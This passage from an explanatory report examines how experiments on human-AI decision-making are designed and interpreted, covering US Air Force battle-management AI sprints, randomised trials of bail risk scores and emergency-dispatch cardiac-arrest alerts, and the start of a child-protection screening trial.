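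| Life span | One session | One session |

A finding about alerts for a commander may not apply to a team without a leader. A silent AI may do little damage when players can see what to do on a shared map, but a lot when one person must gather reports from everyone else. Hughes and Habli found five main types of team among the 54 experiments, from AI assistants to groups, and questioned whether results from one type apply to another.

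The word "team" does not reliably indicate what researchers studied. A widely cited definition, from O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 studies, requires people and AI to have distinct roles and interdependent tasks in pursuit of a common goal. But of 252 papers that Hughes and Habli assessed, 111 used "human-AI teaming" only for the performance of a system with a human and an AI, without further describing how the two worked together. Four of the 57 papers with experiments involved no AI.

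The review covers only some of the experiments on decision aids, because Hughes and Habli searched for one phrase and kept only papers that used it in the title or keywords. They would have missed experiments that researchers described in other terms, such as "decision support" or "human-autonomy teams". Cohen and colleagues presume that most people who work with a decision aid do so in a pair of one human and one machine. For such pairs, many of the team measures above add little, and a single-operator study may be more realistic.

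Studying crews of several people requires experiments with several people, but adding participants does not make a laboratory team resemble a working crew. The 30 people in NeoCITIES's human teams were paid $3 each for 40 minutes and had no history together, whereas a working crew has habits, ranks and shared experience of the software's errors. Hughes and Habli offer researchers a checklist for reporting what kind of team they studied, which would at least help readers judge how closely that team resembles their own.

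## Military staff in the US Air Force's battle-management experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. It ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and a more complex one in May 2026, called MASH, for "Multi-DASH". The participants did work close to their own jobs, unlike the students and online volunteers who played invented roles in the convoy and NeoCITIES experiments. They worked under pressure, with software that companies were still writing. These conditions make the experiments realistic, but they also make it hard to tell how much of the reported improvement came from the AI.

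### Three steps in planning an operation

The experiments use an Air Force model that divides military command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, each decision feeds into the next. The AI tools worked on three:

- "Perceive actionable entity" means deciding what could be done about something, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it.
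- "Match effectors" means ranking the weapons, aircraft and other means available for the job.
- "Generate battle courses of action" means building a full plan, with routes, timing, refuelling and other support.

One problem in DASH 3 concerned a disabled Navy ship adrift. For a problem like this, the first tool might propose protecting the ship, the second might rank a fighter patrol above a destroyer, and the third might add the tankers that the fighters need.

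| Experiment | Planning step | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Decisions seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match effectors | 30 times as many options, in under ten seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of the human planners' |
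| MASH, May 2026 | All three, linked | Faster decisions, with no overall figures |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes DASH 1. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar but not identical one with software that four companies and an Air Force team had built during the event. Six companies and an Air Force team took part in each later experiment. British and Canadian personnel joined the Americans for DASH 3, and members of the US Space Force took part in MASH.

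The unaided run came first in DASH 1, so practice or an easier second scenario could explain part of the improvement, though neither is likely to make people seven times faster. The claim about quality is harder to assess, because the Air Force said only that the software's errors were "on par with human error" and gave no error rate for the software or the people.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a protocol or technical report for any of these experiments. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. But the public results come from press releases and interviews with officers, which don't give the number of crews that took part, the number of plans that were scored or the uncertainty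 in the figures.

### Fast plans that would not all have worked

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, said that human staff in DASH 2 produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI was about 400 times faster per plan. It was 120 times faster at finishing its whole set of plans. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, put the gain at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

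These figures could all be correct if they measure different things. Each might be the time until the software displays its options or the time until the operator chooses one. A commander who wants to know how soon she can act needs the second. Without a protocol, readers cannot tell which time each officer meant.

Some of the AI's plans would have failed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. This kind of error is harder to catch than an absurd one because the plan looks normal to anyone who hasn't checked the forecast. Claude said that two weeks of programming left too little time to build in checks, and that a human would have to confirm the plans for the foreseeable future. In one company's tool, about 70% of recommendations were valid. Ohlund said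 that one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%, but the operators did not test a corrected version.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes for one problem, longer than the human staff took to write three plans. The tools also ranked their options, so an operator could look at only the first few. The validity of those few would then matter much more than the validity of the whole list. The Air Force has not published the validity rate for those top options, which could be far higher or lower than 70%.

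### What 97% against 48% compares

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that human planners in DASH 3 typically took around 19 minutes to create courses of action, of which 48% were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool reached 97%. Ohlund said that the tools could produce plans in under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Ohlund's two figures are slightly inconsistent, since cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes.

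The 97% refers to machine-generated recommendations, so the comparison is between AI and humans. It does not show how well the battle managers did with AI, although they did work with the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Changes by officers like her could have moved the combined score above or below the best tool's 97%. Elizabeth Frost, a psychologist at the 711th Human Performance Wing, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. That may prove true of battle management, but the published DASH 3 figures do not test it, and *AutoAnalysis* found the opposite, on average, in other work.

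Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The battle managers were mostly trained for air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic-warfare equipment. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

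The AI had not seen the material before either. People and software received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, and Ohlund observed that people forgot or misremembered parts of it while the best tools retained everything. The unfamiliar material handicapped people more, because experienced battle managers know their own network and aircraft well, and the experiment took away much of that advantage. The 48% is therefore probably lower than a crew trained for such problems would score on its own equipment, though nobody knows by how much.

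The pressure was also deliberate, which is easier to defend because battle managers do work under stress, and scores from a quiet room might be a poor guide to their performance on the job. But crews faced pressure, unfamiliar problems and substitute data all at once. The Air Force could separate these effects by giving crews both familiar and unfamiliar problems, with short and long time limits for each. If crews did well on familiar problems even when rushed, training them to use ships and satellites might help as much as buying AI. One sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

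### One company's head start

The tool that scored 97% also benefited from a lot of human work before timing began. Its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form the software could use. The human planners had to find the same facts in the original documents. Some of the gap between 97% and 48% may therefore come from the better-organised data. Giving one group of planners the cleaned-up data without the AI would show how much.

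Preparation also affects the claim about speed. If it took 40 hours of staff time and the software then saved 18 minutes on each plan, the time saved would equal the preparation time after about 133 plans (2,400 minutes ÷ 18). The preparation could be well worthwhile if the information stayed the same for months. In a war where missile stocks and airfields change every day, somebody would have to keep the data clean, and the comparison should include their time.

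The DASH simulations also did not fully include weather, which caused the one error that Claude described from DASH 2. According to Henley, staff instead announced effects such as closed airfields or delays by hand. A tool could plan around a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, so the 97% doesn't show that developers had fixed the earlier problem. Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output) is likewise reassuring only about these scenarios, and how reassuring depends on how many outputs the team checked and how closely.

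### Choosing the best of six tools

The Air Force published a viability score only for the best tool in DASH 3. Picking the winner after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is, because the highest score usually includes some luck. In an invented example, six tools each produce viable plans exactly 85% of the time, and experts score 30 plans from each:

- standard error of one tool's score = √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 30) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points
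- expected score of the best tool ≈ 85 + (1.27 × 6.5) ≈ 93%

On average, the highest of six random draws from a normal distribution lies 1.27 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring tool would therefore appear eight points better than it is, even though all six are equally good. In about a quarter of such experiments, the top-scoring tool would get at least 29 of its 30 plans right (97%). A tool the researchers chose in advance would do so only 5% of the time.

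The distortion shrinks as the number of plans grows. With 300 independent plans per tool, the best of the six would be expected to score about 88%. But plans for the same problem are not independent, because a tool that fails to account for the clouds in one plan may do so in all of them, so the design effect for teammates' scores applies here too. If a tool writes 300 plans for each of 20 problems and their scores correlate at 0.3 within a problem, the 6,000 plans provide about as much information as 66 independent ones.

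Luck cannot explain the whole result. Even if the winning tool's true rate were 85%, it would be far above the human crews' 48%. The DASH 3 tools probably also differed in quality, since one company had put so much effort into its data. A more serious problem is that the Air Force compared the best tool with typical human planners. Crews' results presumably varied with their experience, and the best crew may have done much better than 48%. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or to give the winning tool and several crews a set of new problems.

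This matters less when the question is whether anyone can build a useful planning tool in two weeks. One good tool is enough to answer that, so it makes sense to look at the best. In *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund said the experiments were meant to find out whether AI was ready, whether companies already had suitable tools, and how good the AI was. The winner's score suits the second aim well, but measuring how good the AI was requires retesting the winner.

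### Who decides that a plan is viable

A plan for an imaginary battle can't be checked against a correct answer, so somebody must judge it. The public accounts of DASH 3 do not specify who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. An officer who knows might judge the software's plans more leniently, or search them harder for mistakes. An officer who has also spent two weeks helping to improve the software may want it to succeed.

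In MASH, the airmen and Space Force members were both operators and "expert evaluators", and the developers sat directly behind them, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. This arrangement is very good for finding faults, because an operator can point to a bad recommendation and a programmer can correct it the same day, but it is a poor way to obtain an impartial score.

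Blind ratings would not be hard to add. Staff could put every plan into the same format, remove signs of who wrote it, and mix human and machine plans at random. Two experts who had not worked on the tools would then independently rate each plan using criteria fixed in advance. The experts might still recognize the origin of some plans from their style, so they would also guess whether a human or a machine wrote each one. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding has worked.

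The two experts' ratings also show whether "viable" has a clear meaning. Simple agreement can mislead when most plans pass. If each expert calls 90% of plans viable, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common statistic called kappa corrects for this:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts agree on 88% of plans, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.33, which is low. A score of 97% would then depend a good deal on which expert the organisers had asked.

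Even a reliable viability rating measures only part of what a commander wants from a plan. A plan that uses twelve aircraft where four would do could count as viable, and so could one that leaves an airbase undefended. Experts could rank competing plans for the same problem, or researchers could run each plan several times in a simulator and record losses, fuel use and success. However, plans that suit the simulator's assumptions score higher.

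### Linking the tools together

DASH tested one planning step at a time, but an operation needs all of them. Each MASH simulation linked three tools from different teams, each handling a different step, through software that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built. Testing linked tools is valuable because errors can build up along the chain. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, 73% of plans will be free of error. Under the same assumptions, using tools that are right 97% of the time for all 13 battle-management steps would leave 67% of plans free of error.

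Operators can catch mistakes between steps, so the real figure could be much better. It could also be worse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs that are valid for each component may conflict once the components are combined, and warns that errors in such systems are difficult to trace to one component. If a MASH crew chose a bad plan, researchers would have to find out whether the first tool assessed the situation incorrectly, the third produced a poor plan or the crew overlooked a better option.

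The published evidence from MASH is thin. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was continuing, but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia said one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now do five or six in the same time. Frost, who led the laboratory's part in MASH, reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans in the second week. By then the developers had improved the software, and the operators had had a week's practice with the tools and with problems of this kind. An unaided run in the second week would help to separate the effect of the improved software from that of practice.

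### What the exercises were good at finding

Ohlund's team wanted to find problems early and tell companies what to build, and the experiments seem well suited to that. Using unclassified data let several companies and allied forces take part quickly, because approval for new software on classified networks can take months. Realistic conditions also exposed faults that a controlled laboratory task would probably have hidden. In DASH 2, the tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, and companies struggled to combine data from different sources. Battle managers discovered options they would not otherwise have considered, such as observing a target from space instead of sending an aircraft near it.

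In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said that DASH 3 had both junior and senior operators and that his team rotated the allied participants through the exercise. Rotation can prevent one tool from getting all the experts, provided that each tool ends up with a similar mix of experience.

According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model of 52 decisions, told DefenseScoop that "we're not professional scientists". An experiment that helps programmers improve a prototype doesn't need to meet the standards of a trial that decides whether to deploy it. It is a problem, though, when officials present its results as if they came from such a trial. Henley quotes Zall as saying that DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Only days later,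 Claude told reporters that some of the plans would not have worked.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, according to a photograph caption in U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). In an article of the same title, Henley reports that software measured the crews' work with and without the companies' tools and displayed the results to operators and developers after each trial, but she gives no figures. Immediate feedback speeds up development, but it also lets developers adjust their tools to the scenarios on which the Air Force measures them.

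Adding a day at the end of each event could address many of these objections. On that day, the developers would stop changing the software, and the crews would work on new problems with and without the software, in random order. The companies would lose a day of programming. Each event would still have few crews, so the Air Force would have to repeat the test at several events to estimate anything but a large effect with confidence.

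## Randomising AI advice to judges and emergency dispatchers

The crews in the Air Force's first experiment worked without AI and then with it, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Random assignment avoids this problem, and it is possible in real work because courts and emergency services handle thousands of similar cases, and researchers can randomly choose which ones come with advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used such a trial to compare judges alone, judges with advice and the algorithm alone. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomised whether dispatchers in Copenhagen received computer alerts during emergency calls.

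### Bail hearings with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free before trial on a signature bond, without paying anything, or must first deposit cash bail with the court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly chose half of these hearings to include a risk assessment.

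The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a fixed formula, much simpler than modern AI. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge may ignore the recommendation.

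*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, reports that the lawyers on both sides also saw the assessment. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving the assessment to everyone in the courtroom, including any change in what the lawyers argued. In the other half of the hearings, nobody in the courtroom had the assessment, but the researchers still know what it would have recommended.

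Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The table uses counts from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
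| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the formula more often when they could see its recommendation, by 5.6 percentage points, a difference well beyond chance. They set cash bail about equally often with and without the recommendation, so seeing it mainly changed which people had to pay. Whether the judges' decisions improved depends on what each person would have done after release.

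### Outcomes that the decision hides

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would offend on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not. A judge can therefore err by missing an offender or by setting bail needlessly. Researchers can count the missed offenders, because the police arrested them after their release, but they can't count the needless bails. A person who could not pay stayed in jail, and one who did pay may have behaved differently because money was at stake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines in which cases anyone learns the right answer. It also rules out the usual scores for appropriate reliance, which require the right answer to every case.

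Random assignment gets around part of the problem. Suppose that judges decide 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it, and that they either release or detain each person:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released and offended | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 615 | +15 |

Let G be the number of people in each group who would not offend if released. Nobody knows G, but chance decided who went into which group, so G should be about the same in both. Anyone who would not have offended was either released or needlessly detained:

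- needless detentions without advice = G − 600
- needless detentions with advice = G − 615
- change = (G − 615) − (G − 600) = −15

If G is 800, the advice reduces needless detentions from 200 to 185. If G is 650, it reduces them from 50 to 35. The trial can't show how common needless detention is, but the reduction is 15 in both cases. The advice also adds 5 missed offenders, so there are 10 fewer errors in all. If a missed offender is w times as bad as a needless detention, the total harm changes by 5w − 15, so the advice is worthwhile if w is below 3.

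The calculation also assumes that the advice affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. To justify this, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the person under arrest doesn't know whether the judge has the assessment. A Dane County hearing described by PBS Wisconsin casts some doubt on this, because the official who ordered a signature bond said aloud that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". If hearing this made the defendant more or less likely to offend, G would no longer be the same in both groups. The effect is probably small, but a trial could avoid it by asking judges not to mention the score.

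### Little sign of better decisions

The assessment did not significantly change the judges' rate of missed offenders, needless bails or errors overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable effect. If about a quarter of the people released offended, the 95% margin for the overall error rate is roughly 7 percentage points either way, or 70 errors per 1,000 cases. Adjusting for the defendants' characteristics may narrow it a little. A trial of this size could not reliably detect the 10 errors saved in the invented example, which would take around 95,000 hearings in each group.

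The final results were similar. Danser and colleagues report that 28% of people whose hearings included the assessment committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The judges did respond to the scores. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the assessment and 58% when it did not.

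The assessment may have raised or lowered the rate of new crime by a percentage point or two, so Danser and colleagues' conclusion that it "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is too strong. The interim sample implies about 4,700 cases in the whole trial, which would give a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points on new crime.

They offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would offend on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could not have reduced crime much.

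This also weakens the definition of a correct decision. Setting bail for someone who would offend counts as correct even if the person pays and then offends anyway. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose judging each decision by what would happen under both options. That separates people whom bail would stop from those who would offend regardless, those who would never offend, and those who would offend only if the judge set bail. The method needs the stronger assumption that the researchers have seen everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the person's later behaviour.

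Dane County ended randomisation before the results were in, while the researchers still had a two-year follow-up ahead of them. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have an assessment from 3 January 2020.

### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

The formula did not set bail for any group in the trial. The researchers know what it would have recommended in every case, but they often don't know what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. For example, when the formula recommends release and the judge detains the person, they can't find out whether release would have been the right decision.

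Suppose the algorithm in the invented example would release 650 of every 1,000 people. Judges without advice released 560 of those 650, and 60 of those 560 offended. The judges detained the other 90, so anywhere from none to all of them might have offended if released. The algorithm alone would therefore release between 60 and 150 people who would offend, compared with 100 for the judges.

The group with advice narrows this range, because judges who see the recommendations follow them more often. Suppose they released 590 of the algorithm's 650, of whom 65 offended and 525 did not. At least 65 of the 650 would then offend, and at most 125 (650 − 525). Compared with judges alone, the algorithm would have:

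- between 35 fewer and 25 more missed offenders
- between 15 and 75 more needless detentions, because it would release 525 to 585 people who would not offend, while the judges released 600
- between 20 fewer and 100 more errors overall

In this example, the algorithm certainly detains more people needlessly, but it is unclear whether it makes more errors in total. The range would shrink further if the judges released more of the people whom the algorithm would release. A trial that let the algorithm decide some cases would eliminate the range, but the law may not allow that.

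Ben-Michael and colleagues found much the same pattern in the real data. Following the formula every time would have caused significantly more needless bails than leaving the decisions to the judges, while the difference in missed offenders was generally not significant. In hearings without the assessment, the formula would have set bail for 195 people whom the judges released, and released 89 for whom the judges set bail. So unless more than half of those 195 people offended, the formula would have produced more needless bails.

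The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse performance. For new crimes, the evidence clearly favours the judges only if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offender. If the two errors are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive. The 2024 version puts the threshold at 0.35 for violent crime, but this is weaker support for the judges than it appears, because new violent crime occurred in only 5% of cases. By this measure nearly every cash bail is needless, so the harsher decision-maker is bound to look worse. No tested weighting, from 0.01 to 100, favoured the formula.

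Because the method needs only a recommendation for each past case, it also works for algorithms that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often. This result is weak evidence about current models, but running a newer one on the same cases would be easy.

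### A second bail trial, with stricter judges

Imai and colleagues also describe a later trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Utah judges decide from files, without a hearing, so defendants cannot hear the judge mention the score. The researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements, so it is more plausible that they saw everything the judges saw. They randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group.

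Their descriptive tables contain enough information to repeat the calculation from the invented example. Per 1,000 defendants, the figures are roughly:

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 183 | 236 | +53 |
| Released and arrested or cited for a new crime | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| Released with no new crime | 161 | 206 | +45 |

Needless bails therefore fell by about 45 per 1,000, while missed offenders rose by 8. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. By this measure, the assessment improved the judges' decisions unless a missed offender is more than about five times as bad as a needless bail. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups, but random assignment should have kept those differences small.

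Some of the 8 additional missed offenders would also have offended after paying bail, so they don't amount to 8 more people offending. Among all defendants, including those with cash bail, about 16% committed a new crime without the assessment and 17% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The formula recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants in both places. Without it, judges released three-quarters of defendants in Dane County and fewer than a fifth in Utah. Overall, the advice was somewhat harsher than the judges in Dane County and much more lenient than those in Utah, so unsurprisingly it had different effects. Someone who had read only the Dane County trial might have advised Utah against using the formula.

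### Alerts during emergency calls

In Copenhagen, researchers could observe every outcome, because a national registry records cardiac arrests whether or not the dispatcher recognised them. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher should send an ambulance with a physician and tell the caller to start chest compressions. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a computer model transcribed the calls and classified the text, but gave no explanation for its predictions. It updated the estimated probability of an arrest every second, and if this passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

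The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Blomberg and colleagues randomised only the calls that the model flagged, showing the alert in one group and suppressing it in the other. Of 5,242 randomised calls, they then excluded 4,588, mostly because the patient did not have a cardiac arrest. That left 654 confirmed arrests:

| | Alert suppressed | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 336 | 318 |
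| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 minutes | 1.71 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For recognition, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

Across 169,049 calls, the model on its own detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the calls with alerts, it was about 20 seconds faster than they were. A developer who reported only these figures could easily persuade an ambulance service to buy the model, although the trial found no clear benefit from its alerts.

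Part of the reason is that the trial included only arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers without an alert already recognised 90.5% of these, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The model tended to detect arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway, and it couldn't help with the 15% that it missed. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but starting from 90.5%, the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points.

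The selection also makes it wrong to compare the dispatchers' 93.1% with the model's score in the same calls, which is 100% by design because the trial included no arrest that the model had missed. The fair comparison is over all calls, where the model recognised 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%.

### Why dispatchers did not follow every alert

Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the alert group, even with an alert on the screen. At the rate in the group without alerts, they would have missed about 30. The alerts may have helped them recognise some of the other eight or so, but they still missed most of the arrests that the alerts could have helped them catch.

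Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to poor compliance and suggest more training. But the dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Only 0.7% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even a low rate of false alarms produced many more false alerts than true ones. Of the 2,581 calls randomised to show an alert, 82% were not arrests, whereas the dispatchers' own suspicions were right 56% of the time.

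Following every alert might still have been the better policy, because missing a cardiac arrest is so much worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert throughout the trial, they would have found 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest. The trial did not measure how many of those patients would have survived, or whether other patients would have waited longer.

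The main result also leaves out any harm from false alerts, because the researchers excluded those calls. They could have compared the two groups on the 4,283 false alerts to see how often an alert led a dispatcher to send unneeded help.

No later randomised trial of such alerts during emergency calls appears to have been published. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from late 2025, describes the "clear potential" of machine learning in dispatch and cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls. But in the trial, the model performed about as well on live calls as it had on old recordings, and what the dispatchers did still did not clearly improve. Speech recognition has improved a lot since 2019, and a model with fewer false alarms might persuade more dispatchers, but a new trial would have to test that.

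### When one person works both with and without advice

In both Dane County and Copenhagen, the same people handled cases with and without advice. This prevents differences in skill from distorting the comparison, but it allows spillover, in which advice on one case affects how the person handles another. Wang and Baiocchi's warning about randomising case by case therefore applies.

Spillover can bias the result in either direction. A judge who has read several hundred assessments may learn which facts raise the score and apply the formula herself in cases where she doesn't receive one. Suppose dispatchers who have never had alerts recognise 80% of cardiac arrests, and alerts raise this to 90%. If learning from alerts also raises recognition to 86% on calls without them, the trial will show a benefit of 4 percentage points instead of 10. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this kind of learning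 as a possible weakness of their trial.

Dispatchers may also come to rely on the alerts. If no alert appeared during a call, they could not tell whether the model had detected nothing or the trial had suppressed a warning. A dispatcher who was reassured by the blank screen might miss a cardiac arrest that she would have recognised before the model was introduced. The group without alerts would then do worse than dispatchers in a centre with no model, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit. Judges in Dane County did not face this problem, because they could see whether they had an assessment.

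Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that there was no spillover. They limited the analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible, and cite an earlier analysis that was consistent with it. The limit prevents a judge from remembering an earlier score for the same person, but what she has learned from other people's scores could still influence her. Comparing decisions made just after a case with advice and just after one without can reveal a short-lived effect but not slow learning, because every judge has seen many scores by the time slow learning has an effect. To detect slow learning, researchers need decisions from before the trial, or judges who never receive the advice.

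Randomising people instead of cases would largely solve the problem if those people did not discuss their work with each other, but it can greatly reduce the information a trial provides. Suppose five judges had shared the 1,891 cases equally, and decisions by the same judge correlated at 0.05. The cases would then provide about as much information as 95 independent ones, according to the design effect formula. The difference between the groups might mostly reflect which judges happened to be in each. Emergency services employ more dispatchers, each handling fewer cardiac arrests, so randomising by person is more practical there.

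### From one courthouse or call centre to others

The number of cases in a study is a poor guide to how widely its result applies. Ben-Michael and colleagues write of "the same human judge", but the decision-makers in Dane County were court commissioners, and Danser and colleagues refer to them in the plural. Either way, the 1,891 hearings reflect the habits of at most a few people in one courthouse. Another 10,000 of their cases would make the estimate for them more precise but would not show how other judges would respond. The contrast with Utah, where judges started from a very different release rate, was much more informative.

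The Copenhagen result also depends on the skill of its dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics and recognised most of the flagged cardiac arrests unaided. A centre with less experienced staff would have more to gain from the same alerts, if its staff followed them. Centres also differ in language, screen layout and the protocol for responding to an alert. An ambulance service could roughly estimate its own potential gain by running a model silently for a few months and counting the arrests that the model detects but its dispatchers miss. That count is an upper limit on how many more arrests dispatchers could recognise with alerts. In Copenhagen, even with an alert, dispatchers would probably still have missed most of the arrests they missed without one.

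## A randomised trial with child-protection teams

In child protection, a team often makes the decision, rather than one person such as a bail judge or an emergency dispatcher. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial randomised, by family, whether a team could see an algorithm's risk score. The researchers then measured children's outcomes using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. A revised version of the paper (Grimon and Mills, 2026) has a larger sample and smaller estimated effects.

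### From a phone call to a decision

Three-quarters of reports of suspected maltreatment come from people legally required to make them, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker records the allegation, and in most cases a team discusses it the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, each with about five members drawn from a pool of about 170 workers. One member reads out the allegation, others look up the family's history, and somebody takes notes in a shared document. The members must all agree on what to do, and they send an investigator in about 30% of cases. Families they decide not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

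The algorithm predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%. Its developers fitted a fairly simple statistical model to about 500,000 past records. If one child later entered foster care and another did not, the model ranks the first as riskier 76% of the time. It relies mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and does not use race. It also does not use the new allegation, so the team has important information that is not reflected in the score.

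The team sees a score for every child in the household, with the highest displayed most prominently, but no explanation of the scores. Managers encouraged but did not require workers to consult the tool, and trained them not to base decisions on the score alone. For example, state law requires an investigation after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score.

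### Randomising families instead of teams

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The same team might see a score for one family and "no score" for the next. Each family stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again, so the researchers could compare months with the tool to months without it. According to Grimon and Mills, a concurrent trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues at another agency randomised each team's day rather than each family, so a family could move from one group to the other.

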